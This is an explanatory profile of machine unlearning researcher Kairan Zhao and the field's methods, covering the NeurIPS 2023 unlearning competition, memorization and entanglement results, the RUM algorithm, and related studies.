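# Kairan Zhao, machine unlearning researcher at the University of Warwick

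## Who is Kairan Zhao, and what is machine unlearning?

Kairan Zhao is a doctoral researcher at the University of Warwick who works on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it, without fully retraining it. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why some training data is harder to remove than other data, which they say nobody had investigated before. Anyone who has to honour a deletion request needs to know when a method that uses less compute is enough and when only retraining from scratch will work. Zhao also helped to organise a public competition on unlearning in 2023. More recently, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) tested existing methods on a newer family of image models in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*.

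### From control engineering to machine learning

Zhao came to the subject from engineering. A CV from November 2024 lists computer science at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, a diplôme d'ingénieur (the French professional engineering degree) from École Centrale de Lille, and a master's degree in control engineering, also at Xi'an Jiaotong. Zhao's homepage lists Chao Shen, Meng Zhang and Xiaohong Guan as supervisors of the master's. The CV also lists research assistance with SPRITZ, a security and privacy group that Mauro Conti founded in 2011, based mostly at the University of Padua.

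Zhao's work before the doctorate includes *A Secure Intra-Regional-Inter-Regional Peer-to-Peer Electricity Trading System...* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a market where electric vehicles trade electricity with one another. A forecasting model predicts the trading information that the market needs. An optimiser balances the interests of different types of vehicle within each region, while neighbouring regions compete on price in a supermodular game, meaning that when one region raises its price, the others have more reason to raise theirs. Payments run over a blockchain, which is intended to provide security and data privacy. In the paper's case studies, the system produced more total benefit for the region than a traditional energy market or comparable trading schemes, and it computed its results more efficiently.

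The paper came out in December 2022, and in January 2023 Zhao began a doctorate in computer science at Warwick under Peter Triantafillou, who works on unlearning and large-scale data systems. Zhao had used machine learning as a tool in the electricity market work, where privacy was a design requirement, and began studying both directly at Warwick. Zhao now describes the aim as understanding how neural networks memorize and generalize, and finding ways to remove sensitive information while keeping the model useful.

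The doctorate appears to be unfinished. Zhao's homepage still listed Zhao as a "PhD candidate" in late May 2026, and the University of Warwick's *AI & ML Systems People* page listed Zhao among Triantafillou's PhD students at the end of July. Neither page would show a thesis submitted in the autumn.

### Why remove data from a trained model?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Every example affects the same weights, so an engineer can't look up and delete a separate entry for a particular photograph. Erasing the photograph from a company's files doesn't change the weights either.

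Privacy law motivated most early work on this problem, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). (The lead author, Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind, also co-wrote Zhao's 2024 paper.) The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which they may invoke after a company has already trained a model on their data. Another motive is that some training data turns out to have wrong labels or to be poisoned, meaning that an attacker planted it to corrupt the model.

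Generative AI has added to the reasons for unlearning. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025) includes systems that leak sensitive information among the concerns that gave rise to the field, and *Unlearning Data at Scale*, a tutorial at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, adds copyright and safety. It is far from clear that one technique can address all of these concerns. The programme for *Beyond Algorithms*, a CleverHans workshop in Toronto in July 2026, had lawyers and computer scientists discuss whether unlearning has well-defined goals in each area.

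Triantafillou and colleagues think part of the trouble is that "unlearning" refers to two different tasks. They would call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. Suppose somebody wants to remove the influence of two photographs of cats from a model trained on thousands. Untraining those two photographs leaves a model that still recognises cats, because the other cat photographs are still in the data. Unlearning the concept "cat" uses the two photographs only as samples of what to remove, and it succeeds if the resulting model matches one trained on data with no cats.

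Zhao's papers keep the older vocabulary and address the removal of specific examples. This limits how far their results apply to other goals, such as removing weapon-building knowledge from a language model. The outlook for that kind of unlearning is less encouraging. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that fundamental limitations keep unlearning from being a complete means of controlling what AI systems can do. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had lost information, but researchers got different results when they changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

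### The retrained model as the standard

Formally, machine unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. Engineers train the original model on both sets. If they start again from scratch with only the retain set, they get the retrained model. An unlearning algorithm takes the original model and both sets and produces an unlearned model, which should be as close as possible to the retrained one.

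Retraining a model from scratch without the examples to be forgotten guarantees that they have no influence on it, because the new model never trained on them. But retraining takes a lot of computation, so an unlearning algorithm is only useful if it runs much faster.

An unlearned model can still label forgotten examples correctly. The retrained model will get many of them right because it has learned from similar examples in the retain set, and the unlearned model should get those right too. Unlearning only has to remove the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. An algorithm that reduces accuracy on the forget set to zero has usually removed too much, and the resulting strange errors could reveal which examples someone wanted removed.

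"As close as possible" needs a definition, and randomness complicates it. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary from one training run to the next, so two rounds of retraining on identical data give two slightly different models. The sensible comparison is therefore between distributions: the spread of models that retraining could produce and the spread that unlearning could produce. Zhao and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, borrow a definition in the style of differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. An algorithm is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if both of these inequalities hold for every set B of possible models:

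P(retrained model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in B) + δ

P(unlearned model is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in B) + δ

In words, retraining and unlearning must produce models with any given property about equally often. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. For example, suppose B is the set of models that label a certain blurry photograph "dog", and 30% of retraining runs end in such a model. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, unlearning must end in such a model between roughly 26% and 34% of the time. The same must hold for every other property, including ones nobody has thought of checking, which makes the definition hard to satisfy.

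When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, and researchers call the unlearning exact. For neural networks, the only known exact methods require some retraining. For instance, an engineer can split the training data among ten models that later pool their answers, then retrain only the models whose share contained a forgotten example. This takes much less computation than ordinary retraining if the forgotten examples are all in one or two shares, but about as much if they are spread across all ten. Such a system may also be less accurate to begin with.

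Approximate unlearning gives up the guarantee to gain speed. The simplest version continues training on the retain set and relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose the effects of earlier training during new training. A more aggressive version adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, which also tends to make the model worse on other data. The values of ε and δ are generally unknown for such methods.

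Researchers therefore measure how well the model has forgotten, how accurate it remains on other data, and how long the procedure took. Forgetting is harder to measure than accuracy or time. The most basic check is whether the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set matches the retrained model's. This requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The check works for comparing algorithms in a laboratory, but a company answering a real deletion request would have no retrained model to compare with, and if it had one, it could use that model instead of the unlearned one.

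### Memorization and membership inference

How much a model depends on a single training example varies enormously, and the memorization score puts a number on it. The definition comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. For an example i with input x and correct label y, a training set D and a training algorithm A, it is

mem(A, D, i) = P(model trained on D labels x as y) − P(model trained on D without i labels x as y)

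The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose models trained with an image predict its listed label 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so only 20% of the time. The image's memorization score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, which is high.

Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat labeled "chair". A network can learn this label during training, but it would not predict "chair" if it had trained only on the other pictures, so the score is close to 1. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to 0, since models label it correctly whether or not they trained on it. Atypical and mislabeled examples generally have high scores. But Feldman's theoretical work indicates that a classifier must memorize some labels to come near the best possible accuracy when the data has a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of example with only a few instances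 each.

The score has two drawbacks. First, a stable estimate requires training many models, each with different examples left out, and Zhao and colleagues point out in the 2026 benchmark that this takes especially heavy computation for vision transformers. Second, the score is defined by leaving out one example at a time. If the mislabelled cat is in the training set twice, removing one copy changes little, because the model still learns to answer "chair" from the other. Both copies then get a low score, although removing both would make a large difference. A forget set can contain thousands of examples, and their scores need not add up to the influence of the whole set.

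A membership inference attack is a test for whether an example was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident and more accurate on data they trained on. Privacy researchers developed these attacks to expose leaks, and unlearning researchers adopted them to measure forgetting.

The version that Zhao and colleagues use in the 2026 benchmark is based on the loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. They take equal numbers of examples from the retain set, which the model was trained on, and the test set, which it was not, and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their losses. Then they run the classifier on the forget set and count how many examples it classifies as "not in training".

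The target is again the retrained model's figure, which is often well below 100%. Easy images have a low loss even in a model that never trained on them, so the classifier mistakes some of them for training data. If it places 70% of the forget set outside the training data for the retrained model and 55% for the unlearned one (both figures are invented), the 15-point gap suggests that traces of the forget set remain. A figure of 90% for the unlearned model would also be a failure, because the forgotten examples would stand out as unusually unfamiliar. Even if the two models' figures match exactly, an attacker with more information than a single loss value for each example might still find traces that the classifier missed.

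## With whom does Zhao work, and in what public roles?

Zhao wrote the 2024 paper about what makes unlearning hard with three colleagues at the University of Warwick: Meghdad Kurmanji, George-Octavian Barbulescu and Peter Triantafillou, who is Zhao's supervisor. Eleni Triantafillou, who works at Google DeepMind, was also a co-author. The paper lists the two Triantafillous as equal senior contributors.

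Kurmanji also did a doctorate under Peter Triantafillou, studying databases that rely on machine learning models and how to update those models when data arrives or goes out of date. Kurmanji is now a postdoctoral researcher with Nic Lane, according to the University of Cambridge.

The group was working on unlearning before Zhao published on it. Kurmanji, both Triantafillous and Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind released *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* in February 2023, a month after Zhao started at Warwick. Its method, SCRUB, trains a student model to imitate the original model on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set. According to *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), the SCRUB work also showed that removing biases, correcting wrong labels and protecting privacy each need their own measure of success.

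### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

Zhao's first public role in the field came during the first year of the doctorate. In *NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition*, Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues (2023) list Zhao among 14 organisers of what they believed was the first competition on the subject. NeurIPS is one of the largest machine learning conferences. Kurmanji and Peter Triantafillou were also organisers, alongside researchers from Google and from ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs machine learning contests. Zhao's CV from November 2024 describes work on baselines (simple algorithms for contestants to beat), attack models (the organisers used attacks to measure forgetting) and reviewing submitted code.

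The competition aimed to compare algorithms on a common measure and to attract new ones, according to Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (2023). *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), which Zhao co-wrote with 14 others, describes how the competition worked and analyses the results.

In the task's scenario, a model had been trained to guess people's ages from photographs, and some of the people pictured then asked for their data to be deleted. The photographs came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset of faces, and each was labelled with one of ten age groups. The model was a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, which labelled 96.43% of the test images correctly before any unlearning. The forget set contained about 2% of the training images. The organisers put all of a person's photographs in either the forget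 set or the retain set, so the model could not keep learning a forgotten person's face from other pictures.

Contestants never saw the photographs or the models. They submitted code through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and the organisers' system ran each algorithm 512 times. All the runs had to finish within eight hours, which left less than a minute for each. The organisers kept the attacks secret so that nobody could tailor an algorithm to them, and based the final ranking on a new random division into forget and retain sets.

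To score an entry, the organisers compared its 512 unlearned models with 512 models that they had trained from scratch without the forget set. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded every model's confidence in the correct age group, then tried to tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones using that confidence alone. The simplest of these attacks used one threshold and classed every model on one side of it as unlearned. Another used two thresholds and classed models by whether they fell between them, which helps when one group's values cluster more tightly than the other's. The organisers tried many thresholds and kept the result of the strongest attack.

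An attack can mistake an unlearned model for a retrained one (a false positive) or a retrained model for an unlearned one (a false negative). From the rates of these errors, FPR and FNR, the organisers estimated ε, which in the formal definition of unlearning limits how much the two distributions can differ:

ε = max{ log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

If δ is zero and an attack does no better than tossing a coin, both error rates are 0.5 and ε is log 1, which is zero. If the attack is wrong only 10% of the time in each direction, ε is log 9, or about 2.2. A photograph's points halved with each full step of 0.5 in ε, so a photograph with an ε of 2.2 would get a sixteenth as many points as one with an ε of zero. The forgetting score, F, was the average number of points across the forget set.

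The final score also took account of any damage to the model:

Final score = F × (unlearned model's retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (unlearned model's test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

For example, an algorithm whose models were 90% as accurate as the retrained ones on both sets would keep 81% of its forgetting score.

Between 11 September and 30 November 2023, 1,338 people from 72 countries competed in 1,121 teams, a figure rounded up to "nearly 1,200" in the abstract of the 2024 analysis. It was the first competition for 500 of the participants.

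### What the organisers learned

Most entries had an "erase" phase followed by a "repair" phase. To erase, some contestants reset part of the network to random values or added noise to its weights. Others pushed the model towards giving every age group the same probability for a forgotten photograph. Contestants usually repaired the damage by training on the retain set again.

Triantafillou and colleagues compared seven of the top entries with existing methods, including SCRUB, and several entries performed better. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights and received the largest penalty for lost accuracy.

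This is evidence of progress on one task, but the comparison favoured the contestants. They had spent weeks improving their scores on this measure, while the inventors of the older methods may have had other uses in mind. When the organisers moved the algorithms to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the top entries still beat the older methods. All the experiments used the same network architecture.

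The analysis also cast doubt on the most common measure of forgetting, the gap in forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, because some algorithms had similar gaps but very different forgetting scores. Zhao's 2024 paper adapts its main score from the competition's but judges forgetting by this simpler accuracy gap. A good score in that paper is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than a good result on the competition's test would be.

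However, the competition's test requires hundreds of retrained models to judge one algorithm on one forget set, and the most rigorous version in the 2024 analysis requires more than 20,000. Versions that required less computation mostly ranked the algorithms in the same order, although the one the organisers used during the competition underestimated one of the leading entries.

A company answering a deletion request could avoid this cost by relying on tests researchers had done on other data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this would require strong evidence that an algorithm's performance doesn't change unexpectedly between forget sets. Zhao's 2024 paper is about how much performance changes between them, and why.

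### Talks and work for Women in Machine Learning

Zhao has also spoken about unlearning to people who work on policy. On 6 March 2026, Zhao was an invited speaker at a tutorial at WACV, a conference on applications of computer vision. Zhao lists the talk's topic as unlearning, memorization and privacy. WACV's *Machine Unlearning, Privacy, and AI Governance* describes the tutorial's aim as improving understanding between researchers who build unlearning methods and experts in privacy and AI policy, who rarely meet to discuss the subject. Kate Kaye, a former technology journalist and now deputy director of the World Privacy Forum, led the tutorial, and Yezhou Yang of Arizona State University was the other invited speaker. Zhao's homepage had earlier announced an invited talk on the 2024 paper at a NeurIPS event in Paris in December 2024.

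Zhao also reports serving as Student Program and Funding Chair for the Women in Machine Learning (WiML) workshop at NeurIPS 2025. WiML's *call for participation* (2025) lists Zhao as one of eight organisers but does not confirm the title. WiML has run workshops since 2006 to connect women in the field and encourage mentoring. The 2025 workshop invited women and non-binary researchers to present their work and offered travel funding to students and early-career researchers.

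According to the homepage, which is the only source for the appointment, Zhao joined WiML's Board of Directors in March 2026 and was due to serve on its finance committee. The board selects and oversees the organisers of the workshops, according to ICML (2026).

### What Zhao has said about the purpose of the work

Zhao does not appear to have published any essays or interviews about unlearning, so Zhao's public statements on it come from the homepage and co-authored papers. On the homepage, Zhao describes the research as part of AI safety and trustworthy machine learning, covering language models, diffusion models (which generate images) and classifiers. The experiments in the 2024 paper use only image classifiers.

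Zhao and colleagues give two practical reasons for studying which factors make forgetting hard. Engineers who know how algorithms behave on different kinds of deletion request can choose a suitable algorithm, and researchers can design tests around those factors.

In the competition analysis, Zhao and co-authors also warn that someone could misuse unlearning to make a model more toxic or biased by removing good examples. If a language model had learned from examples to avoid toxic output, unlearning those examples could in theory remove that protection.

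### Collaborators on law and policy

Two of Zhao's collaborators have written papers about whether unlearning can meet legal requirements. Zhao did not co-write either paper.

Eleni Triantafillou co-wrote the more sceptical paper, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which has more than 30 authors. In it, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that people confuse removing data from a model with preventing the model from producing certain outputs. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the training data includes people's own photographs of the character. Blocking an output, in turn, doesn't remove the information from the system as a whole, because a filter that stops pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise him.

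Even a simple deletion request can be hard to define. If a person asks a company to remove their photographs, the company has to decide whether that includes family pictures or pictures where the person is in the background. The NeurIPS contestants didn't face this question because the organisers gave them a forget set. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, but they think it could support some legal and policy aims if judges and policymakers are realistic about what a company's best efforts can achieve.

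Kurmanji is more hopeful in a paper on policy. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) identify six ways unlearning might help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. It could improve accuracy, reduce bias, defend against attacks that extract confidential information, undo data poisoning, limit other risks from generated content, and help with copyright.

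Accuracy looks like one of the easier cases. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and removing mislabelled examples could help a system meet this requirement. The company could measure accuracy directly, so it would not have to prove that every trace of those examples was gone, which avoids much of the difficulty Bogen and colleagues describe. But it would first have to find the mislabelled examples, and studies disagree about whether removing only some of them helps or makes things worse.

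Privacy is harder, partly because removing some people's data can expose information about others whose data remains in the training set. Marino and colleagues acknowledge such problems but want researchers and lawmakers to work on them rather than abandon unlearning as a way to comply with the law.

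## What did Zhao find makes unlearning hard?

A forget set picked at random mostly contains ordinary examples, so an algorithm can do well on it and still fail on a request to delete unusual ones. In their 2024 NeurIPS paper, Zhao and colleagues built forget sets that differed in a chosen property and measured how the results changed. They found that unlearning gets harder when the forget set is more entangled with the retain set and when the model has memorized the forgotten examples more strongly. The evidence is stronger for memorization, although later work has strengthened the evidence for entanglement.

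### Scoring the algorithms

The paper's main score is ToW, short for "tug of war", because an algorithm has to forget some data without damaging what the model knows about the rest:

ToW = (1 − forget gap) × (1 − retain gap) × (1 − test gap)

Each gap is the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on that data. If the gaps are 10 percentage points on the forget set, 2 on the retain set and 2 on the test set, ToW is 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.864. A perfect match would score 1. Because the gaps are absolute, an unlearned model that is 10 points less accurate than the retrained model on the forget set is penalized as much as one that is 10 points more accurate.

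A variant, ToW-MIA, changes only the first term. That term instead compares the two models by the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack classifies as "not in training".

The algorithms in the paper include SCRUB and several simpler methods. Fine-tune, the simplest, continues training on the retain set. NegGrad+ also trains on the retain set while increasing the model's error on the forget set. Random-label gives the examples in the forget set random new labels and trains the model on them. SalUn does the same but adjusts only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

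Zhao and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings to get the highest ToW, which can only be measured by comparison with a retrained model. The scores are therefore roughly the best each algorithm can do, and a company without a retrained model should expect worse results.

### More entanglement makes unlearning harder

Before an image classifier chooses a label, it turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures that the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. If the embeddings of the pictures to be forgotten are mixed with those of the pictures to be retained, changing how the model treats one group is likely to affect the other.

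The entanglement score, ES, divides the spread within the two sets by the separation between them:

ES = [average of (φᵢ − μ_R)² over the retain set + average of (φⱼ − μ_S)² over the forget set] / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)²]

Here φ is an example's embedding in the original model, μ_R and μ_S are the average embeddings of the retain and forget sets, and μ is the average over all the training data. The squares are squared distances. Suppose the spread within each set is 4 and the denominator is 1. The score is then 8. If the two averages move closer together and the denominator falls to 0.1, the score rises to 80.

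Because the formula doesn't show how to build a forget set with a particular score, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training examples by their distance from μ. The 3,000 farthest examples became the low-entanglement set, and groups of 3,000 further down the ranking became the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the low, medium and high sets scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. A second measure of the difference between the sets gave the same order. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the second measure adds little support because it differed by less than 0.1% between the low and high sets.

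The experiment used four pairings of dataset and convolutional network: CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) with both ResNet-18 and VGG-16. In every pairing, every algorithm had a lower ToW on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement set, but the size of the drop varied a lot. On CIFAR-10, Fine-tune fell only from 0.952 to 0.908, while NegGrad+ fell from 0.941 to 0.800 and Random-label from 0.767 to 0.443.

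SalUn also did badly, falling from 0.783 to 0.618. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relabelling methods fail because the wrong labels spread to similar retained examples. If a forgotten picture of a dog is very close to a retained one, training the model to label the first "truck" may make it label the second "truck" too, which reduces accuracy on the retain set.

The paper's detailed results support this explanation only in some cases. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, SalUn's retain accuracy was almost 100% at low entanglement and 82% at high entanglement, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, however, it rose from 91% to almost 100%. SalUn lost points on the high-entanglement set there because the model labelled only 41% of the forget set correctly, far below the retrained model's 77%. On CIFAR-100, SalUn forgot almost nothing, and the model still labelled 99% of the forget set correctly,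 compared with 70% for the retrained model.

A bigger concern is that the highly entangled sets also contained more memorized examples. On CIFAR-10, the average memorization score was 0.08 in the low-entanglement set and 0.39 in the high-entanglement set. The original model's ToW, before any unlearning, was 0.944 for the low set and 0.759 for the high set, so the algorithms had more to remove from the high set. Zhao and colleagues point out that each set contained examples with memorization scores from 0 to 1, and conclude that entanglement and memorization are distinct. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in ToW came from entanglement alone.

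A later experiment avoids this problem by changing the model instead of the data. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same English Wikipedia articles. They reserved a small part of each network for biology and varied the share of training steps in which biology articles could update only that part. Models trained with a larger share kept biology more separate from other subjects, which the researchers confirmed with three measures, including Zhao's entanglement score.

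They then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from each model. With two of the methods, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other subjects as the most separated models did for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. Their experiment is still better evidence that entanglement causes damage than the 2024 experiment, which they call an indirect test.

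### More memorized examples are usually harder to remove

For the second finding, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training examples by memorization score. They made three forget sets, using the 3,000 examples with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with scores nearest to 0.5, and the 3,000 with the highest scores. They ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives ToW for the original model and three of the algorithms.

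| | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, medium | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, medium | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tune | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |

The first row follows largely from the definition of memorization. If an example has a score near zero, models label it correctly whether or not they trained on it, so the original model already treats it like a model retrained without it. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model labelled 99.7% of the low-memorization set correctly, but only 23.4% of the high-memorization set. The original model labelled every example in both sets correctly, so its accuracy had to change much more on the high-memorization set to match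 the retrained model's.

The experiment shows how well algorithms close that gap, which the definition doesn't settle. Fine-tune and NegGrad+ closed much of it but still scored lower on highly memorized examples. NegGrad+ came close to overcoming the problem on CIFAR-100, where it raised the score on a set from 0.026 to 0.889. On the low-memorization set in CIFAR-10, both algorithms left the model further from the retrained one than doing nothing would have.

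SalUn and Random-label were exceptions to the pattern on CIFAR-10, where they did best on the most memorized examples. Both sharply reduce accuracy on the forget set, which helps when the retrained model gets most of the set wrong but hurts when it gets nearly everything right. The harm looks much worse when measured with ToW-MIA, on which SalUn scored 0.054 for the low-memorization set. The membership inference attack classified 96% of those examples as "not in training" after SalUn, compared with 1% for the retrained model.

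Zhao and colleagues describe this reverse trend as a general feature of relabelling methods, but in their CIFAR-100 results both methods did worst on the most memorized examples, as most of the other algorithms did.

Two models can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the unlearned and retrained models gave different answers to the same CIFAR-10 picture. For NegGrad+, the rate of disagreement rose from 4.3% with the least memorized forget set to 12.2% with the most memorized one, and it rose for most other algorithms too.

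Entanglement is unlikely to explain the memorization result. On both datasets, the most memorized of the three sets had the lowest entanglement score, so it should have been the easiest to unlearn if entanglement were the cause. Other researchers have since built on the finding. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses memorization scores to construct forget sets of different difficulty.

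Chang and Khanna (2026) argue in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* that stronger memorization makes forgetting easier, which appears to contradict Zhao's finding on memorization. In their mathematical analysis, a model that has memorized unrelated noise is easier to push away from its current state than one that has learned a strong pattern shared by many examples, because those examples all pull the model in similar directions. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with different amounts of added noise, then applied an algorithm that raises error on the forget set. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was about 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, although results varied widely between runs.

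The disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. Chang and Khanna ask whether the model moves away from its original state and its loss on the forget set rises, while Zhao and colleagues ask whether it ends up where retraining would have put it. Results on CIFAR-10 show how they can both be right. Fine-tune reduced accuracy from 100% to 46% on the most memorized examples, but only to 99% on the least memorized. The most memorized examples were easier to disturb, but accuracy on them was still far above the retrained model's 23%.

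### RUM: splitting the forget set

A real deletion request is likely to contain both ordinary and unusual examples, and the results above suggest that no single algorithm is best for all of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed RUM, the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm. It splits the forget set into groups of similar examples, chooses an unlearning algorithm for each group, and unlearns the groups one after another. At each step, the groups not yet unlearned count as part of the retain set.

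They tested RUM on a forget set of 3,000 examples, made up of the 1,000 with the lowest memorization scores, the 1,000 nearest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. To find out whether splitting helps by itself, they first used the same algorithm on every group. They also tried splitting the forget set into random thirds, since any benefit might have come simply from working in smaller batches. Zhao and colleagues report these ToW scores:

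| | All at once | Random thirds | Thirds by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Fine-tune | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-10, SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-100, Fine-tune | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.784 |
| CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ | 0.861 | 0.613 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-100, SalUn | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.614 |

Splitting the examples by memorization helped in every row of the results table, while splitting them at random made things worse, so the benefit comes from grouping similar examples. This helps partly because later steps can repair earlier damage. When SalUn unlearned the least memorized group first, it made the model too inaccurate on those pictures, but accuracy recovered as it unlearned the other groups.

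Choosing a different algorithm for each group improved the score less than splitting did. On CIFAR-10, the best combination did nothing to the least memorized group, used Fine-tune on the middle group and SalUn on the most memorized one, and scored 0.965. Using Fine-tune on all three groups scored 0.937, which was already 0.088 higher than using it all at once. The further gain of 0.028 from choosing different algorithms is uncertain, because the error ranges for 0.937 and 0.965 overlap. Swapping Fine-tune and SalUn reduced the score to 0.911, which is worse than using Fine-tune on every group. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, so choosing between algorithms added nothing.

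The choice of algorithms was also somewhat circular, because Zhao and colleagues based it on their earlier results on the same datasets, and each group of 1,000 was part of the corresponding 3,000 in that earlier experiment. An engineer with a new dataset would not have those results to go by. The combination may not be the best for CIFAR-10 either, since SCRUB scored higher than Fine-tune on the medium-memorization set in the paper's results (0.923 against 0.884).

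The order of the groups made little difference to ToW but sometimes mattered for privacy. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's membership inference result differed from the retrained model's by 3 percentage points when it started with the least memorized group and by 22 points when it started with the most memorized group. Fine-tune did slightly better when it started with the most memorized group. Zhao and colleagues left the explanation, and the wider privacy effects of unlearning in sequence, to future work.

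RUM can save computation by leaving the least memorized examples alone, and most training examples are in that group. However, running Fine-tune three times takes much more computation than running it once, and the memorization scores have to be computed first.

### Removing examples and removing concepts

Leaving examples alone makes sense only if the aim is to remove their individual influence. Triantafillou and colleagues proposed the term "untraining" for this aim in April 2026. ToW measures untraining because it compares the model with one retrained without those examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite Zhao's paper for the observation that a model needs little or no change to untrain examples it hasn't memorized.

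The same approach would fail to remove a concept. Suppose an engineer gives RUM 1,000 ordinary pictures of cats to make the model stop recognising cats. The pictures have low memorization scores, so the CIFAR-10 version of RUM would leave the model unchanged and get a high ToW, even though the model would still recognise cats as well as before.

Membership inference attacks don't solve this problem either. An attack may fail to detect that the 1,000 pictures were in the training data even though the model has kept everything it learned from other cat pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted data in which algorithms designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

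The two tasks are the same when the forget set contains every example of the concept. Wybitul and colleagues came close to this with a forget set of every article that a classifier had labelled as biology. Their result therefore suggests that entanglement matters for removing a subject as well as individual examples.

Some evidence suggests that memorization matters for removing facts, too. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained language models on facts about fictional people, then tried to remove some of them. Facts that appeared in three wordings were harder to remove than facts with one, which fits the idea that stronger memorization makes unlearning harder. But when the retained facts also had three wordings, unlearning worked better overall. Facts were also harder to remove if they shared a passage with facts the model was supposed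 to keep, and giving each fact its own sentence helped.

These results resemble Zhao's, but Wu and colleagues used a different test. To check whether the knowledge was gone, they measured how likely the models were to complete new descriptions of the facts correctly.

### Does difficulty depend on the model's internal mechanisms?

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that earlier work, including Zhao's, treats difficulty too much as a property of the data. They look instead at circuits, the connections between parts of a model that contribute most to a particular answer.

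They first run an unlearning algorithm to find some examples that are easy to remove and some that resist removal, and extract the circuits for both groups from the original model. They then compare any other example's circuit with these two references:

Difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy circuit) / [(1 − similarity to easy circuit) + (1 − similarity to hard circuit)]

A score of 0 means the example's circuit matches the easy reference, and 1 means it matches the hard one. An example whose circuit is 0.6 similar to the easy reference and 0.8 similar to the hard one gets a score of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67.

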